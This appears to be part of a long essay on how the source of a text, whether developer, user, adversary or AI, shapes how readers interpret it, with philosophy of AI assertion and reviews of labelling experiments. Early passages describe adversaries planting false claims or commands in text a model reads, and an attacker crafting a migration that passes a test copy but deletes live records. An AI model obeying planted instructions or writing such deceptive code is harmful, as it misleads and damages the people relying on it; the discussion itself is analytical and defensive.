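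Labels can also be wrong. Suppose one developer label in five is false, and an adversary wrote the text in each of those cases. The engineer's belief should then be 0.8 × 0.897 + 0.2 × 0.163, or about 0.75. If users wrote the falsely labelled text instead, the figure from the user row replaces 0.163, and her belief should be about 0.86. So she needs to know who tends to write the falsely labelled text, as well as how common false labels are. If she won't run a migration unless she is at least 80 per cent sure, and adversaries wrote the falsely labelled text, an error rate of about 13 per cent is enough to stop her.

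### Justified reliance and misreading

The engineer is justified in letting the source affect her interpretation if her estimates match how these sources behave, including how often the labels are false. She can still misread a particular sentence. Even if every developer label is true, if she takes every sentence with that label as a report, she will misread one in ten. This is still reasonable, because "report" is by far the best guess.

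If one label in five conceals an adversary, the same habit leads her to a misreading 27 per cent of the time. If she doesn't know about the false labels, she will also be 90 per cent confident when she should be 75 per cent confident, because she is reasoning soundly from a false premise.

The reader can also make the opposite mistake. If she treats every sentence with a user label as mere wording, she will estimate a 0.5 probability that it is true instead of 0.71. She will also misread it whenever the user was passing on a real test result, which is half the time in this example.

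Distrust of the wording can have a similar effect. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) separates a listener's beliefs about a speaker into identity (what such a speaker typically means and which words they use), knowledge, and fidelity (how reliably the speaker's words match the intended message). In one of its illustrations, an utterance favours the closer of two possible messages by about seventy to one when fidelity is high (0.92), but only four to one when it is low (0.18), so the listener relies more on prior expectations. An engineer who thinks that a model chooses its words carelessly, and who already doubts that anyone tests migrations, might read "has been tested" as a slip for "has to be tested". That reading would be justified only if the model really were that careless.

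### When the source should not matter

A proof that the reader can check line by line resembles Grice's photograph, because it supports its conclusion whoever wrote it. The migration sentence has no such support, but the engineer can get some by running the script on her own copy of the database. Suppose this check passes for 99 per cent of safe migrations and 1 per cent of unsafe ones, and take the beliefs in the table to be beliefs that the migration is safe. A pass multiplies the odds of safety by 99, which raises her belief to 0.999 under the developer label, 0.996 under the user label and 0.95 under the adversary label. The gap between the developer and adversary labels falls from 0.73 to about 0.05. A second, independent check of the same quality would nearly close it.

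This calculation assumes that the author can't influence the check. A competent attacker might write a migration that runs safely on a copy of the database but deletes records in the live one. Passing the check would then be weak evidence of safety, and the source would matter again. Written proofs leave less room for such tricks, though the reader still has to check that the statement proved is the one she cares about.

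The source can also help a reader decide whether a text is worth the time to check. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that who wrote a philosophy paper is evidence about whether it merits attention. He doesn't want a blanket ban on using language models in philosophical writing. One commenter questioned his view that human experts think better than the models do. If the commenter is right, the source is weaker evidence, but readers who don't have time for every paper still need some way to choose.

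### Whose statement is it?

So far the engineer has asked whether somebody reported, requested or planted the sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's output is anyone's statement at all.

One view is that the model itself makes the statement. Williams and Bayne collect reasons for taking this view seriously in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). Developers fine-tune chatbots to be informative, so one function of their output is arguably to give information. People complain of "hallucination" when a model presents a falsehood as fact, but not when they asked it for a story. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw what they have written under criticism, much as people do.

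But many accounts of assertion require the speaker to understand the words, be capable of belief and intention, and keep track of what the audience thinks. Williams and Bayne reply that these abilities come in degrees. They cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

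More capable models would weaken the objections about understanding, but not the objection in *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025). *AI assertion* argues that a speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism but has nothing to lose, and they doubt that current chatbots have anything to lose.

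Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day, and who has only some of the abilities that assertion requires. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject such halfway cases, holding that assertions and promises are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a less human-centred idea of assertion that machines could satisfy. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever haven't developed such an idea or shown that it would be better than existing theories.

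Another view attributes the statement to the developer or deployer. Philip Nickel compares a speaking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The words she speaks convey her father's request. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses all of them. This view works well when an organization has adopted the output in advance, as a database team might if it let a model post test results under the team's name. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody at the company chose or even saw the sentence.

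Williams and Bayne report a further dilemma for the proxy view from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy only reads out a script, it is a mere conduit, which seems to understate what a chatbot does. If it has some freedom in speaking for someone, it makes its own assertions about what that person thinks, so it needs all the abilities that the proxy view was meant not to require.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that the proxy view also misplaces responsibility. Someone who says the bank is open on Sundays is personally responsible to the listener for the claim being true and for having a good reason to make it. When a chatbot says the same thing, Löhr thinks users can make sense of the exchange only by holding the chatbot itself responsible for the claim. In his view, either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility, and he prefers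 the second option. But a court can make a company pay for a false statement without deciding who asserted it, so some of what users need from responsibility may not depend on who made the assertion.

The user is another candidate. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which asks whether AI could write law, considers whether the missing intention could be "borrowed" from the person who operates or created the model. Under Grice's definition, it can't be borrowed when the text is requested, because the colleague who asks for a line in a release notice intends to get a draft and doesn't yet intend anybody to believe that the migration has been tested. She forms that intention when she reads the line and sends it out, and the statement is then hers. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes proposals to treat user and system as co-authors. It points out that these proposals deny that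 the system can be an author, yet give it another role usually reserved for humans.

The last possibility is that the output is nobody's statement. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends a strong version of this view, that the words have no meaning because they lack suitable intentions behind them, though people can still use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who asserts things. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot would then differ from a calculator only in being a better prop for make-believe.

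If the sentence has no speaker, the engineer can still treat it as Grice's doctor treats spots, as evidence of a cause. She asks what usually causes a model to produce these words, and whether a completed test is among the causes. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the reader must do more of the interpreting because responsibility is spread over developers, algorithm, training text and design.

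These positions partly answer different questions. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes over whether models speak conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. The engineer's immediate question is narrower. She needs to know where the sentence came from, and she can find that out without settling who the speaker was. If a model read the log of a completed test and summarized it correctly, it would be unreasonable to say she misread the sentence by taking it as a report, even if no one asserted it.

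### Developers' rules for sincere and performed statements

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to write working rules while philosophers still disagree. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith apply honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so brainstorming and role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying. This distinction only makes sense if Claude can sincerely assert something itself, so for practical purposes they treat the model's statements as ones that can be its own.

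OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 2025 reaches a similar result by making honesty towards the user a default that the user can lift with an explicit instruction. It also gives quoted text in a message no authority over the model, which should treat any instructions in that text as information. Anthropic has the same rule for shared documents and search results.

The rule about quotations protects the model from planted commands but helps less with planted claims. The model can decline to follow "Run the migration" when it appears on a web page, but "The migration has been tested" is information, so the model has to decide whether to believe it and whether to tell the reader where it came from.

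## Experiments on how people understand text attributed to a machine

Psychologists have tested whether readers interpret words differently when they believe a machine wrote them. Most experimenters who label text as AI-written ask readers to rate its quality or their trust in it. Fewer have measured comprehension, through written interpretations, multiple-choice questions, reading speed or brain activity.

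### Whether anyone meant the words

Some of these experiments long predate language models. Gibbs, Kushner and Mills (1991), in *Authorial intentions and metaphor comprehension*, gave people metaphors ("A family album is like a museum"), literal comparisons ("An art gallery is like a museum") and anomalies ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). The researchers attributed these sentences either to famous twentieth-century poets or to a computer program that had combined words from a list at random.

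In the first experiment, people rated how meaningful each comparison was. They rated both the metaphors and the literal comparisons higher when they thought poets, rather than a computer program, had written them. In the second, people decided as quickly as possible whether each phrase meant anything. They accepted metaphors credited to poets faster than those credited to the program, but took longer to reject anomalous phrases credited to poets. In the third, people wrote out their interpretations, and they found more meanings in the comparisons credited to poets.

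The reaction times are weaker evidence than they seem, because the poets' reputation could simply have made people readier to answer "meaningful". They would then accept metaphors faster and reject anomalies more slowly, even if they understood both in the same way. The written interpretations are harder to explain this way. But that result is a count, so it shows that readers found more meaning in the same words, not necessarily a different meaning. People who think a program drew the words from a list also have little reason to keep looking for meaning, which could lower the count.

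A random generator is a poor stand-in for a language model. Readers are right to find no message in random text, but a language model's output depends on the user's request and, because of training, to some extent on the facts. A person may also be behind the output, like the colleague who asked for the line about the migration. The poets are an extreme case too, because readers expect their metaphors to be worth the effort of interpreting. There was no ordinary writer for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the reputation of poetry.

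Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, tested the role of intention without involving machines. In six online experiments, 231 adults watched a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a single toy, and the other held an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the fuller table and asked for a "dax". If it had wanted the toy that was on both tables, it could have turned to the table that held only that toy, so "dax" probably means the different one. In the first experiment, people chose the different toy about 80 per cent of the time, and about as often when the animal only looked or pointed. When a barrier hid the single toy from the animal, people's choices fell to chance.

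In the last three experiments, each with 30 people, Bohn and Frank gave the animal another reason to face the fuller table. The figures are the percentages of choices that matched the inference.

| Why the animal faced the fuller table | With this reason | When it simply turned |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal appeared there and said "hi" | 64% | 75% |
| A bell rang there | 59% | 74% |
| A tornado spun the animal round | 53% | 80% |

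Only the tornado made a reliable difference, although the bell came close. Bohn and Frank point out that an animal responding to a bell still turns on purpose. Samples of 30 are also too small to distinguish a weakened inference from an unchanged one.

The animal's request was still deliberate after the tornado, and only its position was accidental. A model's output can also combine chosen and unchosen parts. An engineer who knows that a system prompt requires a closing line about safety should infer nothing from that line's presence, but she can still take the rest of the message as an answer to her question.

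### Expecting a machine to make mistakes

Brain activity can reveal differences that readers don't report. Researchers record the voltage at the scalp just after a particular word and average it over many trials, so that unrelated activity mostly cancels out. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. In "I take my coffee with cream and dog", the last word produces a larger N400 than "sugar" would. The P600 is a positive wave that peaks between about 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. Researchers first linked it to grammatical errors such as "The spoiled child throw the toys on the floor", and later found it with spelling mistakes and other errors. An N400 or P600 "effect" is the difference between the responses to an odd word and an ordinary one.

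Wu and Cai (2024), in *When a Man Says He Is Pregnant*, argue that the N400 reflects the difficulty of fitting a word to what the listener already knows, while the P600 reflects an attempt to correct a suspected error. They analysed the responses of 60 Mandarin speakers to recorded sentences. Sentences that clashed with a social stereotype, such as a man planning a manicure, produced an N400 effect. Biologically impossible ones, such as a man recalling his first pregnancy, produced a P600 effect, as if listeners suspected a slip of the tongue or thought they had misheard. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) instead attributes the P600 to a discrepancy between a quick, shallow reading and the literal one. On either account, the size of the brain response doesn't show which meaning the listener settled on.

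Rao, Wu and Cai, in *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM*, used both waves to compare how people respond to text attributed to a language model and to human writers. Their first experiment included 58 Mandarin speakers in the analysis. Half believed that a model had produced the sentences they read, and the other half believed that earlier participants had. Some sentences contained nonsense, such as "set the moon" instead of "set the clock". In a second experiment, 56 other people read sentences with a grammatical error, roughly like "Tomorrow, Xiaoming ate a hamburger". The table gives the effects in microvolts.

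| Effect | Attributed to a model | Attributed to people |
|---|---|---|
| N400, nonsense | −0.57 | −1.13 |
| P600, nonsense | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| P600, grammatical errors | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Nonsense attributed to a model produced about half the N400 effect of nonsense attributed to a person, but nearly twice the P600 effect. Rao, Wu and Cai conclude that people expect a model to be unreliable about the world but good at grammar. Its nonsense therefore surprises them less, though they work harder to make sense of it, and its grammatical errors stand out. Consistent with this, participants who thought models' knowledge was more like people's had a larger N400 effect and a smaller P600 effect when they read a model's nonsense, closer to the response to human writers.

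The grammar result is less secure. The difference between the two sources was only marginally significant, and it depends on an unusual result. Other researchers had found a P600 effect with the same kind of error, but here it almost disappeared when readers believed that people had written the sentences. Rao, Wu and Cai suggest that these readers expected people to make mistakes. In at least the first experiment, the groups also differed in more than the label, because the model group had chatted with GPT-4 for about three minutes to make the label believable.

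These experiments also provide little evidence of what readers finally understood. Readers judged whether each sentence made sense or was grammatical, and the researchers analysed only the trials with correct answers, so both groups had reached the same verdict on those sentences. The larger P600 might mean that readers were correcting the model's "set the moon" to "set the clock", which would change the meaning, but the researchers didn't ask them what the writer had probably meant.

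### A joke or a misunderstanding

In a later experiment, the same researchers did ask readers to choose an interpretation. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, somebody says, "I ate fried chicken all day today", and gets the reply, "You ate so healthily!" In a matching version, the person ate salad and the reply makes literal sense. Of the 59 people analysed, 30 believed that another person had written the replies, and 29 believed that an AI companion had written the same replies.

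After the brain recordings, the readers reread the dialogues. Whenever a reply didn't fit, they classified it as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. Each reader had seen 40 dialogues with an ironic reply, and the table shows how many they put in each category on average.

| Interpretation | Attributed to an AI | Attributed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Misunderstanding | 15.7 | 5.9 |
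| Politeness | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Irony was the most common interpretation for both sources, but readers inferred a misunderstanding more than twice as often for the AI as for the person. Cohen's *h* is roughly 0.57 for misunderstanding and 0.32 for irony. The politeness result was not statistically significant.

This is a change in meaning even by a strict standard, because readers took the same words to mean opposite things. "You ate so healthily!" means the person ate badly if it is ironic, but is sincere praise if it is a mistake. Once readers had decided a reply was ironic, the label made no detectable difference to whether they thought it was sarcastic or humorous.

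The size of the effect is uncertain. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have found some of the scripted replies unnatural. Readers might have blamed the AI for these but been too polite to say that a person had misunderstood. The study also had no blind condition, so the difference could come from the AI label making readers suspect a mistake or from the human label making them assume a joke. "Misunderstanding" is also the less flattering answer, which raises a similar problem to "confident" and "conceited" in the research on first impressions. Here, though, a low opinion of the speaker's competence is relevant to the interpretation, because somebody who often misses the point is more likely to have missed it this time.

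It is impossible to say whether these readers misread the replies, because the researchers wrote them and the AI companion didn't exist. A real companion built on a current model is unlikely to mistake a day of fried chicken for healthy eating, so a reader who attributed such a reply to a misunderstanding would probably be wrong.

The brain recordings add less than the classifications, because a small P600 effect can accompany either reluctance to look for an intention or readiness to see one. The effect was 0.35 microvolts for the AI's irony and 0.62 for the person's. Rao and colleagues interpret the smaller effect as a sign that readers put less effort into working out what the AI intended. But the effect was also smaller in readers who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy, and the researchers say that understanding had become easier for them.

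Jokes produced another pattern. According to Rao and colleagues, *A funny companion* (2025) found that puns attributed to a language model produced a smaller N400 than puns attributed to a person, followed by a larger late positive wave. They also mention an older experiment in which people rated irony from a primitive computer about as intentional as irony from a person, and they suggest that more capable machines make people think harder about whether the machine means anything. But the older experiment may have differed in other ways, such as its language and the kind of irony.

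### How carefully the source chooses its words

People also take the limits of human speakers into account. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, used a game much like the earlier example with the blue square and the blue circle. A player sees a red square, a red triangle and a third object, and receives the message "red". The sender has no message for "square" but could have sent "triangle", so a careful sender who chooses "red" must mean the square. Players divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely they thought the sender was to mean each one.

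Some players believed the sender was an adult, and others believed it was a four-year-old. In the first experiment, with 79 people, the square received 70.8 points on average when the sender was an adult and 57.3 when it was a child. Players had been told that the children were writing to an alien, which might have affected the result. In a second experiment, with 160 people, Mayn and colleagues replaced the alien with a photograph of a child. The averages were 70.7 for the adult and 62.2 for the child. Players had no trouble with unambiguous messages from either sender, so they did not think the children were choosing at random.

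The researchers' version of the Rational Speech Act model gives a standard for judging these answers. Let *λ* be the probability that the sender chooses carefully, and suppose that a careless sender picks any true message at random. The probability that "red" means the square is then:

*P*(square | "red") = 2 / (3 − *λ*)

The probability that "red" means the square is 1 if the sender is certainly careful and 0.8 if *λ* is 0.5. It is still two thirds if the sender is certainly careless, because such a sender always uses "red" for the square but only half the time for the triangle. Both averages for the child are below that minimum. Many players, including some who thought the sender was an adult, treated the two red objects as equally likely.

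Other players doubted the child but discounted the message too much. One player left "25% of room for doubt" about the child's ability. If this meant a 25 per cent chance that the child was careless, the model would give the triangle only 11 points.

The players' explanations show why they doubted a sender, which the point scores alone could not have shown. In the second experiment, the few who doubted an adult sender thought that person might have rushed or not paid attention, while those who doubted a child sender wondered about the child's ability. One wrote, "I don't know how good kids are at thinking logically like that."

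Mayn and colleagues also tried a version that described the sender as a four-year-old but left out the photograph and the alien story. In this version, the difference between child and adult was too small to be reliable. They suspect that people need help imagining a speaker before they adjust their interpretation. A short "AI-generated" notice doesn't provide that help, though many readers now have enough experience with chatbots to imagine the speaker without it.

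In 2024, the same three researchers had compared messages attributed to an adult with messages attributed to ChatGPT. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports that people drew fewer inferences beyond the literal meaning of an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT. Yet they rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate in this way highly. They may have believed that ChatGPT could choose its words carefully but doubted that it was doing so for their benefit. In the fried-chicken dialogues, by contrast, readers seemed to doubt that the AI had understood at all.

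People can still fill gaps in a machine's messages. Das and colleagues asked 114 people to monitor four simulated drones with a voice assistant. One version of the assistant always gave full alerts, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other could shorten this to "battery low" if a briefing had told the listener which drone to expect. People using the second version responded correctly to its short alerts only 2.6 percentage points less often than to its full ones. But the experiment didn't test a source label, because nobody in it thought that a person was speaking. The briefing had also given listeners much of the answer, and they could act on "battery low" without considering why the assistant had left out the number.

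### Developer, user and adversary

None of these experiments compares the developer, the user and an adversary as possible sources of an output. Those that involve a machine treat it as a single speaker and usually compare it with a person. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 51 studies of how people and computers communicate beyond literal meaning. Most of that research concerns the machines' abilities, and much less is known about the people interpreting them.

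Researchers could easily adapt the fried-chicken dialogues by telling some readers that the developer had trained the companion to tease people, and others that the user had switched on a sarcastic mode. Either explanation should make "You ate so healthily!" look more like a joke and less like a misunderstanding. If the two explanations had different effects, readers would be distinguishing between the developer and the user, not only between humans and machines.

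The original experiment would need a new answer option to cover an adversary. If somebody had tampered with the companion to encourage bad eating, its reply would be a deliberate lie, which readers could have classified only as "other". Mayn and colleagues' game has a similar limit because it assumes that every message is literally true. A sender who wants the player to choose the wrong object could send "triangle" when the answer is the square. Researchers would then have to ask separately what the message meant and which object to choose.

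No one has tested how readers understand requested wording, either. Bohn and Frank's results suggest that readers would stop drawing conclusions from a choice of words once they knew the apparent speaker didn't make it. The weaker results with the bell and the greeting suggest that a vaguer explanation, such as "written with guidance from a user", might not be enough. An experiment with the migration sentence would therefore have to tell readers who asked for the wording and why. If a one-line label made no difference, readers might have failed to imagine the source, as they apparently did with the four-year-old.

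## Experiments on how people rate and act on labelled text

In most experiments that measure ratings or persuasion rather than understanding, an AI label lowers ratings slightly or not at all and seldom makes a text less persuasive. The effects are larger for personal messages and for labels that disclose someone's motive.

### Accuracy and persuasion

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work, on a page that looked like the BBC's website. For about half the readers, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other readers did. They were also slightly less interested in learning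 more about the policy (0.10 points on a four-point scale), but supported it just as much.

The sample is unusually good because it came from randomly chosen British addresses. Wang and colleagues also told a random half of the participants beforehand what generative AI is and that news organizations use it. This reduced the penalty for the AI label by 0.16 points, although they had expected it to increase the penalty. That implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many British people had heard little about generative AI, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

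The result for policy support is harder to interpret. Everyone in the experiment read the article, so there is no way to tell whether it persuaded anybody. If it didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They credited the message to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or named no author, and measured readers' support for the policy before and after. On average, the message moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026).

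Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). They moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The labels did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

These figures are better evidence about the comparison with no label than about the comparison with a human label. They are consistent with the AI label having removed nearly 30 per cent of the message's effect relative to the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the 86 people who hadn't believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. But 57 of those people came from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may not have been quite comparable.

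The later experiment closest to a replication, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), used live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

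In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of people knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost a third of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Almost nobody could have learned anything new from the label, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when readers are surprised to learn that a machine wrote something. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, only 31 per cent of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message.

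*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially if the human was described as an expert. In another experiment, readers thought a source was less competent once they knew it was an AI, but they thought its advice was just as good and were just as willing to use it.

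Results from conversations also conflict. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment with 554 people in which talking to a language model weakened belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories, and weakened it more when participants thought they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the model was about equally persuasive whether participants thought it was a human or an AI.

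### Labels that readers overlook

In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) had 774 German adults read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. Of these, 383 saw a note below the text saying that ChatGPT had written it, and the other 391 saw no source. All ratings are on seven-point scales, and a positive *d* means a lower rating with the label.

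| Rating | AI label | No label | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.21 | 5.38 | 0.14 |
| Interest | 4.66 | 4.76 | 0.07 |
| How easy the text was to understand | 5.61 | 5.66 | 0.04 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.38 | 4.47 | 0.06 |
| Willingness to share it | 3.65 | 3.61 | −0.03 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But only 159 of the 383 people who saw the note said afterwards that the text had named a source, and only 135 could say that the source was an AI. If the note affected only those 135, an average effect of 0.14 on trust across all 383 would mean about 0.4 among them.

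König and colleagues looked for such an effect and found no significant one. People who noticed the label were less willing to share the text than those who missed it (3.34 versus 3.83). But they also tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so they may have been choosier about what they share regardless of the label.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested author labels on fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one of them. A line above the story named the author as either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, but some participants saw no such line. Of the 300 Americans who took part, 43 couldn't correctly recall who the author was supposed to be. Todasco and Cesare excluded them and a few others, which left 254.

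Readers rated the stories on creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend them. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 when the stories were attributed to the human author, 4.52 when they were attributed to Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. The difference between the human author and Claude was a *d* of about 0.14, the same as for trust in the nutrition texts. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the experiment could not distinguish an effect this small from chance. Readers also rated the stories slightly higher when they were attributed to Claude than when no author was named, which counts against the idea that they were marking Claude down.

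Small effects also appear outside these two genres. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries with posts from a research blog, found that readers did not distrust AI-written text when they knew an AI had written it.

### Messages to friends

The results are very different when a text is supposed to come from somebody who cares about the reader. *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) asked 120 people to imagine Anna, a woman in hospital who either has had a baby or is terminally ill. Her friend Roberta sends flowers and a note that ends, "I'm with you with all my heart." Participants rated the note on five-point scales. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, asked the florist to write it or used ChatGPT, and they rated it again.

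| Writer revealed | Authenticity, before and after | Respect, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83, 4.35 | 4.42, 4.22 |
| The florist | 3.80, 2.15 | 4.35, 3.60 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78, 2.08 | 4.42, 3.40 |

Authenticity ratings fell by about 1.4 standard deviations when ChatGPT wrote the note, ten times the largest effect in the nutrition experiment. They fell almost as far when the florist wrote it. Dorigoni and Giardino write in their summary that ChatGPT caused the steepest declines, but their tests found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the florist. Most of the penalty was therefore because Roberta didn't write the note herself, rather than because of an aversion to machines.

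It's also unclear how far participants were evaluating the note, because someone who has just learned that a florist wrote Roberta's words could call them inauthentic simply as a statement of fact. Ratings of respect are less open to this objection, and they fell less than ratings of authenticity.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared personal messages with other kinds of writing. Its 261 Japanese participants each read four texts and rated each text's author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and highlighted the sentences it had supposedly worked on. GPT-4o had actually written every text in full, and the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences at random.

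As the percentage rose, participants gave the author lower ratings for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Disclosure lowered ratings of trustworthiness and caring most for writers of letters and emails to friends. On scales from −18 to 18, these writers lost about 2 points more for trustworthiness and 3 points more for caring than writers of encyclopedia entries, news reports and instructions, but about 2 points less for competence.

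In both experiments, participants answered the same questions before and after learning the text's source. Many would have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change, which probably made the effects larger. That can't explain all the results, because people who learned that Roberta had written her own note then rated it more authentic. Nakano and colleagues likewise found that some participants thought better of a text's author after being told that AI had written 0 per cent of it.

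### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they compare the AI label with different things. In *Label Over Logic?*, 505 Americans judged the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Trust ratings in the same study were also almost the same with the AI label as with no label.

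When a text has no label, readers' assumptions about its source also depend on the setting. Wang and colleagues' unlabelled article looked like a BBC page, so most readers probably assumed that a journalist had written it. Their experiment, which found a penalty for the AI label, was therefore closer to a comparison between a human and an AI label. People talking to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot knew it was an AI without a label, and the label had no effect.

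The choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues included a human label and still found no significant difference. The quality of the text may matter too, since readers who find good reasons in a text have less need to rely on its author. In *Label Over Logic?*, the labels affected ratings of the fallacious comments, but participants rated the sound ones about equally under every label. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, and a nutrition scientist had checked the texts used by König and colleagues.

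Participants in *Label Over Logic?* also spent about three minutes less on the task, out of nearly half an hour, when the label credited a human or a human with AI assistance. The human label may have made them read less carefully, and so miss the fallacies rather than forgive them. An experiment described by The Debrief doesn't fit this pattern, because an AI label made correct information less credible but misinformation more credible.

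The labels were also worded differently. Readers have more confidence in an "expert AI model" than in "ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence", especially if they had barely heard of ChatGPT. Gallegos and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, who tend to know more about AI than the general public. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a short introduction to the technology reduced the penalty.

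Results also depend on which outcome is measured. People can rate an article as less accurate without changing their opinion of the policy it discusses, because that opinion also depends on their politics and prior knowledge. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing their intentions. The communicators didn't always use the same words, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a label, but it is a reason for caution about experiments that measure only intentions. None of the label experiments above followed people to see whether they changed their diet or voted differently.

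Genre probably explains the largest gap. People read about supplements to find out whether to take them, and correct advice is equally useful whoever wrote it. A note to a friend in hospital contains almost no information, and the friend values it because the sender took the trouble to write it.

### Labels that name a country or a motive

Most of these labels distinguish only between a human and a machine. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, instead varied the company that a chatbot was said to come from. They had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed about government surveillance or about whether social media makes people stupid.

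Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and its supposed nationality made no significant difference. Before the conversation, they trusted the Chinese chatbot's goodwill and integrity less (*d* = 0.26), but not its competence. Afterwards, they rated the two chatbots about equally objective. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who couldn't remember the chatbot's name or country, so participants can't have overlooked the label, as many did in the nutrition experiment.

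The researchers could rule out an effect on persuasion larger than *d* = 0.28, but an effect just below that would still matter. The evidence of no difference was also weaker when the topic was government surveillance, where one might expect Americans to care most about a Chinese company's interests.

A Chinese company is not necessarily hostile, and nothing in the introduction suggested that this one was. None of these experiments attributes the same text to a hostile state. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that Chinese people's trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and in ChatGPT is linked to their national identity. But people who trust one of these products more may be reacting to differences in the answers.

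Telling readers a source's motive has had clearer effects than telling them its nationality. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. People were less persuaded if they had first read an attack portraying ChatGPT as politically biased. Resisting persuasion here meant keeping a false belief, so a label that makes readers more sceptical doesn't always make them better informed.

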